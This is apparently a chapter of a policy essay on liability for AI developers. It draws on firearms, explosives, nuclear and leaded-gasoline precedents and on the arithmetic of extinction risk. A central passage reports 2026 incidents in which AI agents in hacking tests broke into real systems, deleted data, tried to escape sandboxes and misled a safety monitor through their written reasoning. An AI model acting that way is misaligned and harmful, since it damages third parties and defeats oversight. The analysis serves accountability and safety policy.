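*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less ambitious use of liability, which is to make developers record what they know about their systems and how they decide which risks to take. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio. Many tugs had no radio, but the court reasoned that one was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that a court could similarly find a developer negligent for not following voluntary AI standards, even if many other developers don't follow them. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Many developers appeared not to have such a plan in 2025, so a court might already find them negligent.

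Kierans and colleagues take the nuclear industry as their closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators owe after a radiation accident at the amount the industry can insure. Kierans and colleagues would offer a similar cap to AI developers that earn a federal safety certificate. They also cite research finding that Japanese officials, before the Fukushima disaster, habitually overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures.

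The record-keeping is a good idea, but the limit on liability is risky. Like Shavell's utility, a company with capped liability has no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. The certificate would have to provide that reason, and nobody yet knows what a company should have to do to qualify. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits come too late to prevent some harms, and that regulation has to prevent those.

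### The taxi and the Faust parameter

When harm cannot be undone, the main question is how much risk to accept beforehand. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. Any sane passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

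Häggström thinks a developer deciding whether to release a new model has even more reason to hold back than the driver. Nobody knows the probability of disaster, billions of lives are at stake instead of four, and the developer hasn't asked the people at risk. He admits that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, which weakens his comparison, since a passenger with a dying child in the car might tell the driver to jump.

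Häggström uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept. He borrows it from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. Aaronson defined it more narrowly, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

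People soon mistook this for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but then gave the same figure, about 2%, as his estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He later joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had taken the geometric mean of his worried friends' 50% and his other friends' 0.1%, which is 2.2%.

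In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson wrote that he had been wrong about civilisation's greatest challenge and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for decades, had been right. Aaronson did not give a new Faust parameter, the amount of risk he would accept. He did not need to, because learning that a danger is greater than you thought is a reason to raise your estimate of it but no reason to accept more of it.

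Häggström won't say how much risk he would accept, but he puts the current risk in double digits, well above that level. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

### How the risk adds up

A limit of 2% per release would be far too high, as Häggström warns, because other releases would follow. If each release has a probability p of causing extinction, humanity survives one release with probability 1 − p and survives n independent releases with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of extinction at some point is therefore

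1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of releases | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 3.3% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 9.5% |

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th release. Nine companies that each released four models would make 36 releases. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each release's risk would have to be below about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

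The formula assumes that the outcomes of different releases are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose all developers rely on the same safety method, and there is a 2% chance that it has a fatal flaw, which would appear at the first release. If humanity survives that release, the later ones are safe, so the total risk stays at 2%.

A less extreme case is an even chance that every release is safe and an even chance that each one carries a 4% risk. The average risk per release is still 2% at the outset, but the total risk over 35 releases is 38% instead of 51%. Real outcomes are probably linked in this way, because developers use similar methods and many releases are small updates to an existing model.

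The risk may also change from one release to the next. If models become more dangerous as they become more capable, three successive releases might carry risks of 1%, 5% and 20%, for a combined risk of about 25%. Better safety research would lower these risks.

So the 35th release has no special significance, but Häggström's warning still holds. People who would accept a 2% risk of extinction presumably mean 2% in total, and a single company that took a 2% risk with one model would use up all of it. Carmakers and drug companies also take some risk with every new product, but they can learn from their first disaster.

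### Physicists who considered the end of the world

Corporate history has no good precedent for this kind of decision, but physics has a few. Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it wouldn't, and three of them studied the question more closely. Häggström quotes the end of their report, where they called "further work on the subject highly desirable".

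The report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so it can't show what the people in charge had read before they went ahead, although Häggström treats it as a warning that the project ignored. It does suggest that the physicists still thought the question needed work.

He finds a close match in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without help, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The stronger reason for the comparison is that in both cases the people who wanted to go ahead also decided how much doubt was acceptable. The similar wording means little, because scientists end all sorts of papers by asking for more research.

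In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared it might create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that in the worst case could set off a chain reaction and destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how two groups of physicists reviewed the danger and concluded that the machine was safe. They relied heavily on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

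In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent argued that the reviews' upper limits on the risk were not small, given what was at stake. If a review shows only that the risk is below one in 50 million, for example, it still allows for up to 160 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Kent also objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had set the standard for going ahead without involving the public or professional risk managers.

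In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent tested how reliable the safety arguments were and called for someone to play devil's advocate against them, though he did not claim that the collider was too dangerous. A devil's advocate seems a sensible precaution for AI developers too, especially as they can't point to a natural version of their experiment, as physicists could with cosmic rays.

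Some of the reassurance about the collider turned out to be faulty. According to *The Black Hole Case*, both reviews contained serious mathematical errors that understated the risk, and the press had lost interest by the time this came out. The physicist Frank Wilczek had also dismissed the idea that such a machine could make black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions.

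### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation of risk tells us how likely a disaster is if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that we also have to allow for its being wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher. One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals.

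*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same allowance for error, this more confident estimate also rises to about one in a million.

AI developers can't be nearly as sure of their arguments as physicists can. If a safety argument for a new model has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1% chance of extinction, the risk is at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000, however low it would be if the argument were sound. That exceeds the limit of one in 1,700 per release needed to keep the combined risk of 35 independent releases below 2%. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions would help, so there is good reason to pay for independent safety research.

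This correction makes little difference to an estimate like Amodei's 10%, because the chance of error is only important when the estimated risk is tiny or very high. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone should also lower their estimate to allow for a mistake in their reasoning.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Critics sometimes object that people could never do anything if tiny probabilities of enormous disasters counted, but the paper considers this irrelevant to AI. It compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

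### Disasters that leave survivors

Ordinary precedents still apply to most AI disasters, because most would not be existential. If a swarm of AI agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to the internet, the damage would probably bankrupt the developer, but there would still be victims, courts and records of what the agents had done. The developer could not excuse itself by saying that AI is unprecedented if it had hidden warning signs, as the tobacco companies did, or explained away an alarming test result, as Merck did with Vioxx.

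Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat every serious AI accident as a step towards extinction. If patients die because a hospital's AI system gave the wrong doses, the case calls for an investigation, compensation and a better system, and a debate about extinction would probably hinder that work.

A developer may not know in advance which kind of disaster it is risking, but it can choose steps that it can reverse, such as offering a new model to a few customers first. Publishing the model's files is irreversible, so a developer should have much stronger evidence of safety before doing so.

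## Danger from what a product can do: firearms, explosives and AI capability

Ford could have strengthened the Pinto's fuel system without making the car less useful, but a hunting rifle that couldn't kill anything would be useless. Some of the danger from AI also comes from what makes it useful. A model that is good at finding weak points in computer networks can help a hospital fix them or help a thief break in. Firearms and explosives are therefore the best precedents for working out what a company owes when it can't remove a danger without ruining the product.

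### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. One pistol in a batch has a cracked barrel.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Every pistol of a certain model fires when dropped.
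- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. A box of dynamite carries no notice that old sticks can go off when someone moves them.

A well-made pistol used in a murder has none of these defects. It matches its design, its buyer knows that bullets kill, and nobody can design a pistol that shoots attackers but not victims, or dynamite that shatters rock but not a house.

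Some states have kept the institute's 1965 rule, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than its ordinary buyer would expect. A comment on that rule gives good whisky and good tobacco as examples of products that can harm people without being defective. An ordinary cigarette would probably have passed this test, and the case the tobacco companies lost in 2006 was about fraud.

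Critics can still fairly say, in some cases, that the maker could have made the product safer. A lock can stop a child from firing a gun, but no lock will stop an owner who wants to kill someone. Where safety features can't prevent the harm, a critic has to argue either that the maker was careless about who got the product or that nobody should sell it.

Maryland's highest court accepted a version of the second argument in 1985, when it held makers liable for crimes committed with cheap, short-barrelled handguns, which it considered almost useless for sport, self-defence or police work. The state legislature overturned the decision three years later. An AI developer would be in a similarly weak position if it sold a model that was good only for breaking into computers, but the leading models have many other uses.

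### Firearms and other people's crimes

In 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers. They argued that the companies' careless sales, especially in states with weak gun laws, had supplied an illegal market. Another plaintiff, Stephen Fox, was permanently disabled when a friend shot him with a gun the friend had apparently bought out of a car trunk. Nobody found the gun, so nobody could identify its manufacturer.

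A jury found that 15 of the 25 manufacturers at the trial had distributed their guns negligently. It set the damages for Fox and his mother at $4 million. Three companies had to pay a total of $522,000 of this, each in proportion to its share of the national handgun market.

The manufacturers won on appeal when the New York Court of Appeals held in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001) that they had owed the plaintiffs no duty of care in marketing their guns. The guns were "concededly not defective", and if anything the problem was that "they work too well". Being able to foresee a harm does not by itself create a legal duty to prevent it. A gun usually reached a criminal through a wholesaler, a shop and several later owners, sometimes including a thief, and the manufacturers controlled none of these people. A duty to everyone a criminal might shoot would also have been almost unlimited.

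But the decision depended heavily on what the plaintiffs had failed to prove. Federal data for 1998 showed that 1.2% of dealers had sold more than 57% of the crime guns traced to dealers then in business. The judges noted that these dealers might simply have sold more guns overall, and that the government did not tell manufacturers the results of its traces. They added that a manufacturer might well have a duty to stop supplying a distributor that it knew, or had reason to know, was regularly selling to traffickers. According to the New York Appellate Digest, another New York court later distinguished *Hamilton* in *Williams v. Beemiller* because the *Hamilton* plaintiffs had shown no connection between specific manufacturers and the criminals.

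Legislatures have disagreed about how far to protect gun makers. California courts read a state law shielding gun makers as barring negligence claims. The legislature repealed that law in 2002 and declared that companies must use ordinary care in designing, distributing and marketing guns, as *A Farewell to Arms* (2013) recounts.

Three years later, Congress took the opposite approach in the *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005), which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The Act has several exceptions. People can still sue over a defect in design or manufacture, unless someone fired the gun in the course of a crime. They can also sue if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and this led to the harm.

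The families of nine Sandy Hook victims relied on the exception for companies that break marketing laws when they sued Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand. In December 2012 a 20-year-old man had murdered 20 children and six adults at the Connecticut elementary school, using a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The families argued that Remington's advertising, which included the slogan "Consider your man card reissued", promoted the rifle for violent assaults and so broke Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices.

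In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed this claim by four votes to three. It rejected a broader claim that selling such a rifle to civilians was negligent in itself. Remington went bankrupt, and in February 2022 its four insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer. Under the 2019 ruling, though, a company can be responsible for how it promotes a lawful product that works as designed. The nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026 rely on a similar statute, California's Unfair Competition Law.

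Mexico tried a different way around the federal law in 2021, suing seven American gun manufacturers as accomplices in dealers' crimes. It alleged that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, refused to control those dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an accomplice must take an active step to help a crime and must want it to succeed. Mexico had named no dealers, and the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not to shops. At most, Mexico had plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law and did too little about it, which Kagan called "indifference".

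Kagan compared two earlier cases. In 1943 the court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than any ordinary practice needed and encouraged him to buy more. In 2023 it rejected a claim that Twitter and other companies had assisted a terrorist attack, even though the companies knew some of their users supported the Islamic State.

Two law professors, Chemerinsky and Kutz (2025), had urged the court to decide for Mexico. In *Amicus Brief of Dean Erwin Chemerinsky and Professor Christopher Kutz*, they argued that "business as usual" is no defence for a company that knows what its customer plans to do. They cited a company that sold a photograph knowing that the buyer would alter it and wrong someone. Their argument seems right, but that seller knew about one buyer and one plan, and Mexico could not show that the gun makers knew anything so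 specific.

The ruling is a poor guide to whether the gun makers behaved well. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to police, a line highlighted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). But she also wrote that responsible manufacturers "might well impose constraints" on how their guns reach buyers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Congress had wanted legislatures, not courts, to set the terms of gun control. That is a reason for judges to hold back, but it doesn't excuse a manufacturer for ignoring a dealer it knows is crooked.

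The ruling also did not give gun manufacturers general immunity, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* noted. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a manual for lawyers who sue the industry, says plaintiffs "can and do win". The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would broaden the industry's protection and dismiss the pending suits it covers. AI developers have no comparable federal immunity, so *Hamilton* is a better guide to their position than the decision against Mexico.

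### Explosives and the Oklahoma City bombing

Someone who blasts rock in a town has to pay for the neighbours' broken windows, however careful the blasting was. This is strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. The American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

1. how likely the activity is to cause harm
2. how serious the harm is likely to be
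3. whether reasonable care could remove the risk
4. how common the activity is
5. whether it suits the place where someone carries it out
6. whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

Courts weigh these factors together, and none is decisive alone. Blasting usually qualifies because even a careful crew sometimes breaks windows, few people do it, and the neighbours have no say.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities normally applies to the people who set off explosives, not to those who make them. In *Copier v. Smith & Wesson Corp* (1998), the Tenth Circuit similarly rejected the argument that making handguns is an abnormally dangerous activity under Utah law. A factory can make handguns without endangering the people who live near it.

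The distinction also mattered after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, in which Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols destroyed a federal building and killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI, which they believed had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. They alleged that the company had labelled an explosive grade as fertiliser and sold it through a farmers' cooperative in Kansas, and that it could have used an additive to prevent the fertiliser from exploding. According to their complaint, a speaker at an industry meeting in the early 1970s had warned that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load of the fertiliser into a town.

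In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc*, Russell (1996) dismissed the suit without a trial, even assuming that all the factual allegations were true. Under Oklahoma law, a later act breaks the link between a company's carelessness and an injury if the act is independent of what the company did, enough by itself to cause the injury, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell held that the bombing met all three conditions. ICI could have foreseen that a terrorist somewhere might use its product, but the judge considered the attack too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable. He also found that the product was not defective, and that strict liability covered people who used explosives but not companies that made or sold them.

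An appeals court upheld the decision in 1998, according to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*. A similar suit over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, *Port Auths. of NY and NJ v. Arcadian Corp*, also failed.

Parts of Russell's reasoning are hard to accept as a moral judgment. He thought the fertiliser label made a bombing less foreseeable because most buyers would be farmers, so ICI benefited from the mislabelling that the victims complained about. He also measured the danger by what an ordinary buyer, such as a farmer, would expect, which is of little use to a victim in an office two hundred miles away.

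He was more convincing when he said that ICI had no reason to suspect these particular customers. That defence is weaker for anyone who sold the same product afterwards, because by then everyone knew what it could do. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the sort of control the victims thought the industry should have had all along.

### People who misuse AI

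When a person uses an AI system to do harm, its developer is in roughly the position of a gun or fertiliser company. The model did what the user asked, and the same capability is useful to honest users. So the developer's responsibility depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has, and how foreseeable the harm was.

On access, most of the reasons the judges gave in *Hamilton* are weaker for AI. A gun maker loses track of a pistol once it leaves the warehouse, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close an account at any time. The developer therefore doesn't need a government trace to learn that something has gone wrong. The exception is the worry about unlimited liability, which is at least as strong for AI because one model could help criminals harm people in every country.

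A developer that publishes a model's files is closer to the gun maker, because it can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. But the developer could have kept the files and sold access to the model, whereas a gun maker can't sell the use of a gun without handing it over. Because the developer chose to give up control, it can't use its lack of control as an excuse.

The cases about accomplices also suggest that a developer is like Twitter if it knows only that some of its millions of users must be criminals. It would be much closer to the company that sold the morphine if it could see that one account was being used almost entirely for break-ins and offered that customer a discount for using the model more.

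The nearest equivalent of ICI's missing additive is a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic uses such filters to stop customers from hacking with its models. The filters also block a lot of legitimate security work, so Anthropic turns them off when it tests how well a model can hack. A developer can give the public a filtered model and let approved security professionals use a less restricted one. American law already treats explosives this way, requiring licences and records for blasting materials but exempting fertiliser.

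A filter can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every criminal. If it blocks most attempted break-ins and inconveniences a few honest users, leaving it out is hard to defend. But if it makes the model useless to hospitals trying to protect their networks, the developer has a dilemma, and limiting access is probably the better precaution.

AI developers' weakest defense is that they could not have foreseen the crime. ICI persuaded a judge that the bombing was too extraordinary to expect. A developer that tests its models for hacking and biological weapons, and warns investors about both, could hardly make that argument about either. Under *Hamilton*, foreseeing a crime may not be enough for legal liability. Foreseeability matters more to moral blame, at least when the developer could easily have prevented the harm. The criminal is still the main person to blame, and the developer's carelessness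 may not reduce that blame.

### When a model acts outside its instructions

A pistol does not choose a target and fire on its own. If one goes off when nobody has touched the trigger, people call it defective, even though pistols are made to fire. Loss of control over an AI system looks more like this kind of defect. The harmful act may need great skill, but the complaint is that the system used that skill when it should not have.

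The AI intrusions of 2026 are the best test of whether this distinction works in practice. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins by Claude models. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January, and it later disclosed all four to investors. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a target machine to retrieve hidden information. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

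| Model | What it did | What appeared in its reasoning or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database | It kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
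| An internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system | It concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It had been unable to abort the task |

In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as mistakes in how people had set up the tests. TechSpot quoted the company as calling them a "failure of operational security". If that explanation were complete, they would resemble a firing-range accident in which somebody had put the targets in front of a house. The gun would have worked properly, and the people running the range would be to blame.

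In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have relied only on what the models had written to make such strong claims about their beliefs. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behaviour. They had shown "biased reasoning", which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and "recklessness", which meant being willing to do harm to complete a task. Recklessness in this sense describes behaviour and does not require the state of mind that it does in criminal law.

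Researchers restarted models partway through the incidents and changed what they could see. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but carried on in most of the reruns.

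Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred without the open connection. But a separate case makes it harder to put most of the blame on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

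Other developers have had similar problems. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which began in July when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment. They also cite news reports of agents gaining access to an Australian government health database, sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and getting past a paywall to read vote counts in Georgia. These incidents vary greatly in seriousness, and getting past a paywall is weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming.

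ICI could say that two terrorists had chosen to turn its product into a bomb. In the Claude incidents, no outsider committed a crime that the developer could blame. The testing company made an error, but a careful company ordinarily plans for errors by contractors.

### Can capability and defect be kept apart?

The behaviour of Mythos 5 fits the idea of a design defect surprisingly well. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of looking for a way around the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version, mainly because its employees found that version more usable. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

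In a later experiment, Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and gave it a wider range of these exercises. That copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. A safer design seems to have been available, so the complaint that the maker could have fixed the product applies again.

Anthropic did not know all this when it made the choice. It had little evidence that the exercises helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version it chose did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. The decision looks like a reasonable guess that turned out badly, though a more cautious company might have run the later experiment before releasing the model.

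The other kinds of defect fit less well. A manufacturing defect normally affects one unit out of many, but every copy of a model is the same. Every copy can still depart from what the developer intended, because developers train models instead of building them from a blueprint. Anthropic had published accounts of milder behaviour of the same kind, which might serve as a warning to customers, but they were no use to a company that had never heard of the test and found its records deleted.

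Anthropic also tested eight of its models in simulations based on the incidents. In one, the model faced a capture-the-flag task that it could not solve within the rules. In another, it could complete a programming task only by escaping its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
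| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried hardest to escape in the simulation, while Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, never tried. So bad behaviour does not simply come with capability, and a developer can apparently make a model behave better without making it less able. The figures need some caution because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were correct whenever they concluded that it was fake. Anthropic is also unsure how precisely the tests rank its models.

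Capability and defect are still connected in at least two ways. Persistence helps an agent finish a hard job, but it can also lead the agent to ignore a boundary, which may be why employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 without the extra exercises. A more able model's defects may also be harder for its overseers to detect, even if the model isn't trying to hide them. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

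Capability also determines how much damage a defect does. When PyPI asked for an email address, Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an address. When that didn't work, it found a free email service that PyPI had failed to block. A weaker model with the same disregard for boundaries might have given up when asked for the address.

Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into one company and it breaks into ten, the first break-in is misuse and the other nine are at least partly loss of control. The developer can blame the criminal for the first, but that is a much weaker excuse for the rest.

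### What makers of dangerous things owe

A company does no wrong merely by making an inherently dangerous product. Otherwise, nobody could sell kitchen knives or the "unavoidably unsafe" medicines that the law allows. The company's duties depend mainly on how much it knows about its users and how much control it keeps over them. A gun maker that learns that a shop supplies traffickers should stop its guns from reaching that shop, whether or not a court would force it to. A developer that can monitor how its model is used has to look for abuse and act on what it finds, because it has the means to do so, which gun makers mostly lacked.

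An AI developer also has to be careful about what it promotes. Remington's insurers paid after a dispute about its advertising, although the rifle was legal and worked as designed. A developer that advertised a model's skill at getting past other people's security would deserve similar criticism, even if every customer so far had used the model honestly.

Stricter duties apply when the developer runs the dangerous system itself. Smith & Wesson and ICI could argue that they only made the product and someone else used it. Anthropic and its contractor did not have that defence when they ran hacking agents with the safeguards off, which is closer to blasting than to selling dynamite. Few organisations run such agents, and doing so could seriously harm people who have no say in it.

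The case for strict liability is weakest when reasonable care could remove the risk. In these four cases, cutting the internet connection would apparently have done so. An ordinary negligence claim therefore covers them well enough, and the records that Kierans and colleagues want developers to keep would help to prove it. If agents become able to escape from well-built sandboxes, reasonable care will no longer be enough, and testing them will be much more like blasting in a town. A developer that tests them anyway should then expect to pay for any damage they cause, even if it took reasonable care.

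The developer has the same duty as any other manufacturer to find and fix the defect. A low rate of misbehaviour is not a defence by itself if the model is becoming more powerful. If a new model oversteps its instructions half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, it does five times as much damage overall.

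## Risk to people who never chose the product: leaded gasoline and PFAS

Smokers choose to buy cigarettes, though less freely than it seems, because the tobacco companies hid what they knew and nicotine makes it hard to stop. Still, someone who learns the truth can decide never to start. A child who walked to school along a busy road in 1970 breathed lead from other people's cars, and an honest label on the gasoline pump would not have protected that child.

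The child was a third-party risk bearer, someone endangered by a product they neither bought nor used. Most people at risk from an AI catastrophe are in the same position, and even paying customers can't escape the danger by cancelling their subscriptions. Tobacco is therefore a misleading precedent in one important way, because it suggests that a company has done most of its duty once it tells customers the truth and lets them choose.

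*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) distinguishes between those who bear a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it, though these roles can overlap.

| | Decides on the risk | Benefits | Bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed adult smoker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of a leaded gasoline company | Yes | Yes, greatly | A little |
| Driver who buys leaded gasoline | Partly | Yes | Yes |
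| Child living by a busy road | No | A little | Yes, heavily |
| Executive of an AI company | Yes | Yes, greatly | Yes |
| Person who has never used AI | No | Perhaps greatly, later | Yes |

AI executives have more at stake than the owners of a gasoline company did, because an extinction would kill them along with everyone else. But sharing a risk doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. Passengers can object to a bus driver who speeds, even though he is risking his own life too.

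### The deaths of 1924

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. General Motors called the product "Ethyl". Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the sellers kept the word "lead" out of the company name and the sales literature to avoid alarming the public.

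Scientists objected before leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. In October 1922 a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust on busy streets. An official there advised against an investigation, because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for the data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked whether anyone had considered the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had thought about it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Midgley was still confident that the average street would be almost free of lead.

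General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces how the contract changed. At first the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment. Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation asked for and got the right to approve them.

Five of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died between 26 and 30 October 1924, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of severe poisoning. A supervisor suggested that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Workers had also died at a General Motors site in Ohio and at a DuPont plant called "the House of the Butterflies" because so many people there had hallucinated insects. New York City, Philadelphia and several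 states banned leaded gasoline.

Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show that it was safe. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

### Robert Kehoe's demand for proof

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought together industry, labour and public health experts in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and argued that civilisation depended on better motor fuel. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, granted that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government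 noticed.

Robert Kehoe, a physician General Motors had hired the year before, gave the reply that decided the matter. He said the company would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment" if anyone could show that "an actual hazard exists", but that nobody should abandon such a useful product "on the basis of opinion".

Waiting for proof of harm heavily favours the seller, because the company goes on selling while other people look for that proof. The company loses nothing if the product turns out to be harmless, but if it is harmful, proving so takes decades, and the company keeps the profits from those decades while the public bears the harm. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes the historian Alan Loeb's summary: "The general public was dealt all the risk". The lead industry also paid for most of the research for the next forty years,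 much of it by Kehoe, so the people asking for proof largely controlled the research that could provide it.

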